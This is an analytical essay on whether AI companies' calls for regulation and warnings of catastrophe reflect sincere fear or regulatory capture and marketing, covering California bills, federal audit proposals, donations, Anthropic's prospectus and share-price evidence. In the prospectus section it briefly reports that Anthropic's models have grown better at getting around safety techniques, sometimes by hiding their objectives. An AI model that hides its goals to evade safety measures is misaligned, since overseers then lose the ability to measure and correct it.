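AI companies have been asking governments to regulate them since 2023. If a company asks for a law that would cost it money or slow it down, the request is some evidence that its leaders fear what they are building. But a law can hurt a company's competitors more than the company, and then asking for it is no sacrifice. David Sacks and Yann LeCun think the AI companies want such laws.

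### How a company can profit from a rule it has to obey

Economists call this mechanism raising rivals' costs, a phrase from a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. A security review or a team of lawyers costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or ten million, so it takes a bigger share of a small company's income. Suppose, with invented figures, that every AI developer needs a licence that costs $20 million a year to get and keep.

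| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Profit before the law | $6 billion | $15 million |
| Cost of the licence | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Result after the law | Profit of $5.98 billion | Loss of $5 million |

The small developer closes. If all its customers move to the large one, which keeps 30 cents of every dollar as profit, the large developer earns another $30 million. It ends up $10 million better off than if the law had never passed. But if the law exempted developers with less than $500 million in revenue, the small company would stay in business and the large one would lose $20 million. The size threshold can therefore determine which companies a safety law helps.

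LeCun worries more about how regulation would affect open models, whose weights anyone can download. Once the weights are published, the developer can't take the model back or watch how people use it. If a law required every developer to be able to shut down its models, OpenAI could comply at some expense, but a developer of open models could not.

Lawmakers can end up serving the companies without anyone bribing them. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, the companies know more about it than officials do, and a few of them have most of the resources. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask experts for help, and the dominant companies readily provide it.

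Companies also find allies who want nothing for themselves. The economist Bruce Yandle described such alliances in 1983, using the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws because legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for laws that made the bootleggers money.

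Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a handful of AI companies and kept out start-ups and open-source projects. He warned that the bootleggers tend to win. Andreessen's own firm invests in start-ups, so he would gain if lawmakers believed him.

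Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, write that talk of existential risk can benefit companies in several ways, including by leading to red tape that entrenches large ones. They add that well-meaning academics who talk about this risk may unintentionally promote corporate interests. They also write that a company can benefit without any new law, by calling for regulation of some future superintelligence and so avoiding regulation of the products it already sells.

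In Yandle's example, the Baptists who supported a law on moral grounds and the bootleggers who profited from it were different people. A founder who fears AI and owns a large share of an AI company has both motives, so the most useful evidence of his sincerity is whether he supports laws that would cost him more than his rivals.

### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025, while still in the White House, Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The following month, LeCun wrote that people seeking regulatory capture were using dubious studies to frighten everyone so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Both men had an interest in lighter rules, since Sacks is a venture capitalist and LeCun was still working for Meta, which had released many open models.

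The technology industry's past offers some evidence against the claim that AI companies want regulation to keep competitors out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator for AI, partly because special interests might capture it. Yet it concedes that in recent decades technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Large firms have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. AI companies could be an exception, since few earlier technology firms told legislators that their product might kill everyone.

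If Sacks is right, the companies should have supported strict rules, especially rules that cover small developers. Their record since 2023 does not fit that prediction well, though it doesn't make them look selfless either.

### Licences in Washington, lighter duties in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Licensing would have bound OpenAI, which had the most capable model at the time, but it would also have suited the company, which could afford the lawyers and would probably have had a say in the standards. However, Altman told the senators that he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. Later that month, OpenAI likewise proposed that developers below a significant level of capability should need neither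 licences nor audits.

That exemption weakens the accusation of regulatory capture but doesn't fully refute it. Start-ups that stay small pose no threat to OpenAI, and a competitor that grew past the threshold would need a licence just as it began to threaten OpenAI's business.

OpenAI asked for less regulation in Europe, where lawmakers were writing an actual law. Billy Perrigo reported on documents he obtained from the European Commission in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (June 2023). OpenAI argued in a paper sent to officials in September 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a category that brings strict duties under the EU's AI Act. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the wording OpenAI had objected to and gave the makers of such models a shorter list of duties. In May,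 after his Senate appearance, Altman had said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he withdrew the remark within days.

A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have welcomed the European rules, because smaller developers would have found them even harder to meet. OpenAI seems to have wanted to avoid the burden. This is still a commercial motive, and it fits Bristow and colleagues' suggestion that companies ask for regulation of future systems while avoiding it for present ones. Someone who sincerely feared AI might also have argued, correctly, that GPT-3 was too weak to need strict rules.

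### California's bills

The clearest test was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it exempted nearly every start-up. Developers of those models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them if they broke the rules and caused a disaster.

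OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. No such federal law existed, and none had any immediate prospect of passing. Opposing the bill put OpenAI on the same side as Meta, whose leaders weren't frightened of AI, although some critics have written as though the frightened companies all wanted regulation.

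Anthropic took a middle position. In July it asked Wiener to drop a proposed new state agency and to limit the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of its changes. In August Dario Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic could argue that its changes made a clumsy bill workable, but they also weakened a law that would bind Anthropic and so reduced its own risk.

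Musk supported the bill, which would have covered xAI's largest models too. He had less to lose than OpenAI, since xAI was trying to catch up with the leaders and might have benefited from anything that slowed them. The bill applied only to the most expensive models, a limit designed to spare small competitors. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

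In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom signed that September. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires frontier model developers with revenue above $500 million to publish their safety frameworks. Frontier developers of any size must report serious incidents. Anthropic was already publishing a framework, so the law required little change from it while making competitors publish theirs.

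In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the evaluators who audit AI systems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). One sets standards for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Both suit companies whose chief executives had just promised to admit outside evaluators. The laws deal with auditors' qualifications but do not settle whether developers must let auditors in, a question on which Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him.

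### The call for national rules

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements on 9 September 2026. OpenAI's Chris Lehane then backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, but the company did not endorse the whole bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this support as the first OpenAI had given to a federal requirement for outside assessment.

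The bill's thresholds count against the idea that OpenAI wanted to burden small rivals. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, explains that the heaviest duty falls on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years. They must hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety framework is good enough, including for models they use only internally. Smaller "large developers" must publish a framework and have an auditor check once a year that they follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic are well above the revenue threshold, and their spending on computing suggests they would meet the spending threshold too.

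The newsletter's writer still sees a way for established companies to benefit. If only a few organisations qualify as assessors, a growing company could wait months for approval while its money runs out. The bill's sponsors foresaw this problem and would have a government office examine the market for assessors every year. OpenAI would benefit more immediately because the bill overrides some state laws, leaving it fewer to obey.

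OpenAI was also backing the milder of two plans. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said third-party audits were inadequate and wanted the government itself to review the most advanced models. Both plans would bind OpenAI, but under Gottheimer's it could not choose or pay its reviewer.

In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily disabled its two best models because of the government's order about foreign nationals, and OpenAI made significant changes to another model at the government's request. The companies had not helped to write these restrictions, and both complained that the government had gone further than the safety problems it had found justified, according to *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. The administration then considered a regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, with the industry helping to set the standards.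 Hassabis had proposed something similar that week, and Altman and Musk, who seldom agree, both praised his plan.

This looks like a wish to be regulated only by friendly officials. But someone who sincerely fears AI could also object to the June order, because the government had given no specific reason for it and it did nothing to make the models less dangerous. Such a person might reasonably prefer published standards that apply to everyone.

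Altman's interview with Politico in October is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's call for mandatory rules a month earlier. He recommended a "lighter touch regulatory stance" and said the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits. The columnist Michael Hiltzik, in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), concluded that the industry welcomes only regulation it has designed itself. Mandatory audits are compatible with a light touch if the audits cover only catastrophic risks. OpenAI's current products would then be fairly free of regulation.

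Amodei's November proposal to require developers to wait before using a new model for capability research is the hardest for Sacks to explain. If the law used the same trigger as the shorter wait Anthropic has adopted for itself, only a company whose model advanced the frontier would have to wait, and its competitors could use the time to catch up. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed this, and a company trying to protect its lead would have asked for a rule that restricted its competitors instead.

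### Who chooses the auditor

An audit restrains a company only if the auditor can risk displeasing it. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI auditors with the credit-rating agencies that approved risky packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks paid for the ratings, and if one agency refused to give the top rating, a bank could go to another. Although the government had certified the agencies, they had more to lose from turning away customers than from giving wrong ratings.

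Jack Clark, an executive at Anthropic, helped design a version of this system with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in 2023. The government would set safety standards and license private regulators, and each company would choose its own regulator. Scholl points out that their version let a private regulator impose real penalties on its client, and that a later proposal from Fathom, a nonprofit outside the industry, dropped this power. The plan co-written by an AI executive was therefore stricter on this point.

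Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators in 2026 and also wanted a say in what they published. In September Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control, according to two people cited by Reuters in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have relaxed its position with some evaluators.

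Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could reveal whether it had removed anything major. Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but readers may need some of the same details about how a model was trained to judge how dangerous it is.

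On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought OpenAI had voluntarily picked credible partners, but noted that they would not get the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

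Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology raises a more basic problem, that outside testers cannot make a company act on what they find. A September paper she co-wrote warns of capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The paper also says that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. For instance, an audit that looks only for catastrophe could miss discrimination by a hiring program.

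### AI money on both sides of the elections

AI investors, executives and companies have also funded rival political groups. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour light national rules and opposes those who want strict state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards.

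Brockman was spending his own money, so his donations don't prove what OpenAI wanted. But they make OpenAI's call for mandatory rules less convincing, since its president was helping to elect candidates who preferred weaker ones. In 2017 he had asked himself how to reach a billion dollars, and by 2025 he had a much larger fortune, which strict laws could have reduced.

Anthropic's donation fits both a sincere wish for regulation and the strategy Sacks described. The financial sacrifice was small, less than a day's revenue at the company's rate at the end of 2025. But the donation made enemies of people with far more to spend, in a year when Anthropic was already fighting the administration.

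### What policy experts worried about

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. The experts mainly worried that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Sacks's fear that strict rules would crush start-ups was not their main concern.

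In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said companies exert influence by setting the agenda, or helping decide which problems lawmakers discuss. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, the capture of academic research in 10, and the control of information in 9. Even sincere alarm could set the agenda, because a senator who spends a hearing on extinction has less time for copyright.

The study records what 17 people believed and didn't measure whether the companies had changed any law. Its interviews took place before the largest political donations and the 2026 bills. But its account of regulatory capture fits what happened in Brussels and Sacramento better than the usual accusation does. OpenAI's requests generally left it with lighter duties than the alternatives under discussion, while Anthropic supported some rules that would bind it, though it softened at least one of them first.

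### Ninety-three pages of risk

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it first sells them shares. The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Risks take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company and sold its own shares in June, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks.

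Musk's and Amodei's stated estimates suggest that they are about equally worried, so the difference in length doesn't show that Amodei is more than twice as frightened. The two companies have different businesses, lawyers and histories, and Anthropic also had to cover its dispute with the Pentagon and attacks by its own models.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, sometimes by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. The company acknowledged that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization". It also warned that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

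### Why the law rewards a long list

American securities law gives companies good reason to include these warnings whatever their leaders believe. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue a company if the documents for its share sale contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact they needed to include. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In a share sale as large as Anthropic's, a serious omission could have been extremely expensive, while adding another paragraph of warnings took a lawyer a few hours.

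Courts also tend to protect optimistic forecasts when a company publishes specific warnings with them. The Securities and Exchange Commission asks companies to keep their lists of risks relevant, but if a list runs past 15 pages, the company only has to add a summary of up to two pages. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

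Before the filing became public, the website The State of AI argued that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with little consequence, but that a prospectus would be different because a company can be held liable for what it says there. Liability does discourage a company from understating a danger, but it discourages exaggeration much less, because investors seldom sue over a disaster that didn't happen.

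Anthropic also had little choice about mentioning extinction. If the prospectus had omitted it, any future plaintiff could have quoted Amodei's public estimates. Suppose, with invented figures, that in this position 97% of companies with sincerely frightened leaders would include the warning, as would 90% of companies whose leaders used the fear only as marketing. The likelihood ratio is about 1.08, so an observer who had put the chance that the leaders were sincere at 50% would raise it to 52%.

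The specific claims are more informative. Whether Anthropic's models have learned to hide their objectives is a question of fact, and the company had no commercial reason to invent such an embarrassing fault. But if the claim is true, a lawyer would have insisted on including it even if nobody at Anthropic was afraid, so it is better evidence about the models than about Amodei's motives.

Chakravorti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks* that Anthropic listed its public statements about AI's dangers as a risk because they "may be used against us in litigation". A company that has predicted a disaster would struggle to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen it. Warnings therefore carry some legal risk, though nobody can yet say how much.

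Chakravorti mainly objects that the prospectus treats every harm as a possible expense for Anthropic and doesn't account for what other people might lose because of AI. It does so because its purpose is to inform people who might buy the shares. It is still peculiar that Anthropic had to present the end of humanity as something that might adversely affect its business.

### What the founders told investors

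The prospectus opens with a letter from Anthropic's seven founders. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), they name four dangers: misuse, loss of control, abuse by authoritarian governments, and economic disruption. They say they founded the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and present the share sale as a step towards that goal. In their account, their warnings and their fundraising support each other, because a careful company needs money to stay at the front of the field.

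Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the founders mentioned existential risk only briefly in the prospectus, treated alignment as a fairly ordinary problem, and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If they talked about extinction mainly to impress investors, they should have emphasized it there. Reporters called the warnings extraordinary because they were comparing them with other prospectuses, while Mowshowitz was comparing them with Anthropic's usual statements.

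This is evidence that Anthropic's founders and bankers did not think warnings of doom would help sell shares. But if the company described AI in more frightening terms to the public than to investors, it doesn't look especially candid. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but about a month later the company delayed training its next model without waiting for others to slow down.

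The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders kept control of the company by jointly holding a single share with 50.1% of the votes, so the public can never outvote them. A separate trust, whose members include experts in AI safety, can elect most of the board. But Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

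Founders would want to keep the votes whether they feared that shareholders would demand faster development or were unwilling to let anyone else decide. Other technology founders have kept similar power without claiming that humanity was in danger. The founders' power over the trust is harder to justify as a safety measure, because if the trust tried to slow Anthropic down, the founders could overrule it with their employees' support.

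## Whether alarm pays, and whether it follows money or events

Anthropic's founders mentioned extinction only briefly when they asked the public for money. This fits poorly with the commercial explanation, which assumes that AI companies gain from alarm. Critics usually take that gain for granted. Researchers have tested parts of the assumption, but seldom whether alarm brings in money.

### Why fear might sell

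Someone who warns that a product could end civilisation also tells people it is very powerful. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made this point in the BBC article *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. She called the warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Altman, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He was criticising a competitor, so the accusation may be marketing too, but he knows how AI companies win customers.

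There is some evidence from psychology that a warning can attract people. In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested whether warning labels on violent television programmes put viewers off or made the programmes more tempting. They found that the labels raised interest.

Their result doesn't transfer easily to AI. A viewer who ignores a label risks an unpleasant hour, and may have wanted to see the violence anyway. A bank doesn't choose software for its accounts because it wants excitement, and an investor who believes that AI may kill everyone has no obvious reason to expect a good return. The warning would have to convince them that the software is unusually capable, and that appeal would have to outweigh their fear of it.

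### What experiments on AI warnings have measured

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) came closest to testing this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

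The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

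This gives the commercial explanation a little support. But someone can become more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe without wanting to buy it to write software. The second experiment also included a question about how powerful people thought AI was, which is closer to what a marketer would want to know, but the article reports no result for it.

Fear can also make a message less believable. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared a frightening article about AI with a hopeful one and a mixture of the two. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers giving the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found that article less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear. An advocate who wants people worried might accept that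 loss of credibility more readily than a company about to ask the same people for money.

At the Harvard event on AI and extinction, the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% after the talk and discussion, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates the most. The study had no control group, and some of the audience may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

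People seem harder to persuade when they haven't chosen to hear the message. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups. In the first, the script cited Musk, Altman and Amodei, and participants saw the predictions of disaster as implausible fearmongering. In the second, the moderators left out the three men and described the Hugging Face attack instead. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Focus groups are small, and the two rounds may have differed in other ways. Still, if naming the most famous AI leaders adds so little to a warning, their alarm probably isn't very effective advertising to the general public.

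In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the campaigners' side. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, whereas concern rises when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to act, so the team was looking for messages that would achieve this.

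Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether a warning makes people more willing to invest in an AI company. Researchers could test this by showing professional investors a description of an invented AI developer and asking what they would pay for a share. One group would read only the description. A second would also read a warning from the chief executive that the technology might escape human control, and a third would read the description and a boast about how capable the technology was, with no mention of danger. If the boast raised the price as much as the warning did, alarm would have no commercial advantage over ordinary advertising.

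### Unpopular with voters, and unnecessary for Nvidia

Polls suggest that alarm has not made AI popular. Only 26% of US voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News poll in March 2026. If AI companies had spent three years frightening people for profit, they would have reason to regret it, since unhappy voters elect politicians who pass strict laws. But the poll can't show that the leaders' warnings caused the hostility. People also dislike AI because they fear for their jobs or are tired of fake pictures, and they would still have those reasons without warnings of extinction from leaders such as Amodei.

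A company also doesn't need to be popular if its alarm impresses a few hundred investors and corporate buyers. Share prices are a better guide to what these people think, and they show that a company can reach a very high valuation without raising alarm. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion and Microsoft $3.8 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Anthropic ended its first day at about $1.27 trillion, counting only the shares then outstanding. Meta had passed $1 trillion by 2024 while its chief executive was playing down the danger.

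Alarm might still help a younger company that lacks the established products of Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, but some bankers seem to doubt it. *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (The State of AI, June 2026) claimed that the companies' bankers wanted the frightening language toned down before the share sales. The claim is second-hand and the website is not a strong source, but it fits Mowshowitz's impression that Anthropic's prospectus was calmer than its usual statements.

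### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

A company could also benefit from alarm without selling anything, if talk of extinction kept people from noticing the harm AI was already doing to them. The journal Nature made this charge in a 2023 editorial that urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Bender makes the same charge as Nature, naming environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers as the neglected harms.

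Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss how to respond to research on smoking and disease. They decided to call for more research instead of disputing the findings directly. AI companies, he writes, take a radically different approach by flooding the public with warnings about possible future dangers.

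The comparison with tobacco can support the opposite conclusion. Tobacco executives played down the harm of cigarettes because they expected fear to reduce smoking and lead to more regulation. If they were right about their own interests, an AI executive who talks up the harm of AI is taking a considerable risk.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument step by step. The argument's first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects draw attention away from real harms.

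They find little support for either. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy without predicting the end of the world. Among politicians, California's governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophes. Attention isn't fixed, since someone who starts reading about extinction may go on to read about bias.

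Their reply on investment is weaker than it looks. They are right that there is no evidence that talk of extinction raised investment, but nobody had run a suitable experiment to find out. ChatGPT could account for most of the investment, and alarm for some of it. They also concede that trade-offs exist. A regulator worried about present harms might spend the budget on removing bias from training data, which someone focused on extinction could consider useless. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

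Hoes and Gilardi tested the argument's claim about public opinion, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first experiment, people who had just read about extinction rated AI slightly more capable of causing these present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with distraction but narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. People in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

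That is fairly good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make the public forget everything else. But a survey measures what people think minutes after reading. Senate hearings, newspaper pages and foundation grants are limited, and more of them could go to extinction risk even if public opinion stayed the same. Neither the experiments nor the philosophical analysis measured that or examined what the leaders intended. An executive might hope that talk of extinction will distract people and be wrong, or might distract them without meaning to.

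### What Anthropic's share price could reveal

Economists have a standard way to find out whether an announcement made a company more valuable, called an event study. They estimate how the share price would have moved on that day without the announcement, and subtract that from what it did:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The part in brackets is the prediction. β is how much the share price usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is the share's usual return when the market is flat. Researchers normally estimate both from months of earlier trading.

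Anthropic's shares have had a public price since 19 November 2026. Before that, investors agreed a new valuation only every few months, such as the $965 billion set in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Nobody could tell how much of the change between rounds was due to a particular speech. A speech's effect is also hard to isolate at the other large developers, because OpenAI is still private, DeepMind is a small part of Google's parent company, and Musk's AI business shares a stock with his rocket business.

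| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November | Offered to investors at $83 |
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, peaked at $115.10 and closed at $97.17 |
| 24 November | Fell below $83 for the first time |
| 25 November | Touched $73.85, the lowest so far |
| 30 November | Closed at $106.45 |
| 3 December | Closed at $121.04, 46% above the offer price |

The first-day prices come from The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the low from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

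The fall on 24 November shows how the calculation works. Anthropic's shares dropped 6.6% that day while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 1.4%, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026). Anthropic has too little trading history for a reliable estimate of β. If α is zero and β is 1, the abnormal return was −5.2%. If β is 2, the predicted fall is 2.8% and the abnormal return is −3.8%. There had been no major warning about AI, but a filing the night before had revealed that Amodei had sold more than 3.37 million shares for over $280 million. A researcher would have to decide whether investors were reacting to that sale or to the wider sell-off in AI companies, or whether the fall had no specific cause.

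The most interesting day so far is 30 November, when Anthropic announced its training delay and Amodei published the second part of his essay. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Even if the market had risen 2% and β were 2, the abnormal return would be almost 12%. On its face, this strongly supports the view that alarm pays.

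But three other things could have raised the price that day. The investment bank Baird published its first report on the company, recommending the shares and predicting they would reach $125, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. The MSCI change forced some funds to buy. And the rally had already begun, with the shares gaining more than 10% in the previous session, before anybody outside the company had read the essay. Investors may also have expected a delay because the prospectus had mentioned one, and an event study can only detect news that surprises them.

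Comparing Anthropic with similar companies removes some of this noise. It rose 34% in the week to 2 December, while CoreWeave rose 23% and Nebius 18%, according to *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026). That leaves about 13 percentage points that a general recovery in AI shares doesn't explain. However, CoreWeave and Nebius rent computing power to AI developers, so news about Anthropic's plans could move their shares too.

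A single day will never settle the question, and a series of warnings might not either. Suppose Anthropic's abnormal return varies by 6% from day to day, an invented figure that looks reasonable after such a start. With ten warnings, the average effect would have to reach about 3.7% for a researcher to distinguish it from chance. That is worth roughly $60 billion per warning at the market value of $1.63 trillion that CNA reported on 3 December. To detect an average effect of 1%, or $16 billion, a researcher would need about 140 warnings.

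Effects too small to detect would still matter to the people involved. Each of Anthropic's founders had shares worth more than $20 billion after the first day, so a 1% rise would make each about $200 million richer. Amodei sold 3.37 million shares for $280 million, or about $83 each, which was the offer price. He therefore gained little from the later rally on those shares, but he kept far more shares than he sold.

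Anthropic listed only two weeks ago, and nobody seems to have published an event study of its warnings yet. In the nearest published work, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tests whether shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk earn different returns from other shares. Shen sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of risk. Only news about misinformation was reliably linked to returns. Shares that did best when such news increased earned about half a percentage point more per month than those that did worst.

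Shen found that when this "misinformation" news peaked, it was mostly about governments, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, so investors may have been responding to clearer rules rather than to danger. There was no usable measure for the category covering failures of AI systems themselves, which would include loss of human control, and the data end before any specialist AI developer had gone public. The result therefore does not show how a chief executive's warning affects his own company's share price.

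Even if a good study eventually found that warnings raise Anthropic's share price, it wouldn't show why Amodei gives them. Investors might pay more because the warnings make Claude sound powerful, or because a careful company is less likely to face ruinous lawsuits. A finding that warnings lower the price would be stronger evidence about his motives, because the warnings would then be losing him money.

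### Three dangers that outsiders could check

In a few cases, people outside the company have been able to check whether a warning was accurate.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text, and published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Altman later called the fears "misplaced".

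Critics like this example because the same people are still giving warnings. Amodei helped to write the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director. Soon afterwards, in March 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take investment, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But OpenAI could have been wrong and still sincere. It had warned about spam and fake news, much more ordinary dangers than extinction, and it released the model once the feared misuse failed to appear. Someone trying to preserve the mystique of a forbidden product would have withheld it for longer.

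The case does show that an AI company can misjudge what its own model will do in the world. The company gained publicity from the mistake and lost very little, so it had no strong reason to be more careful next time.

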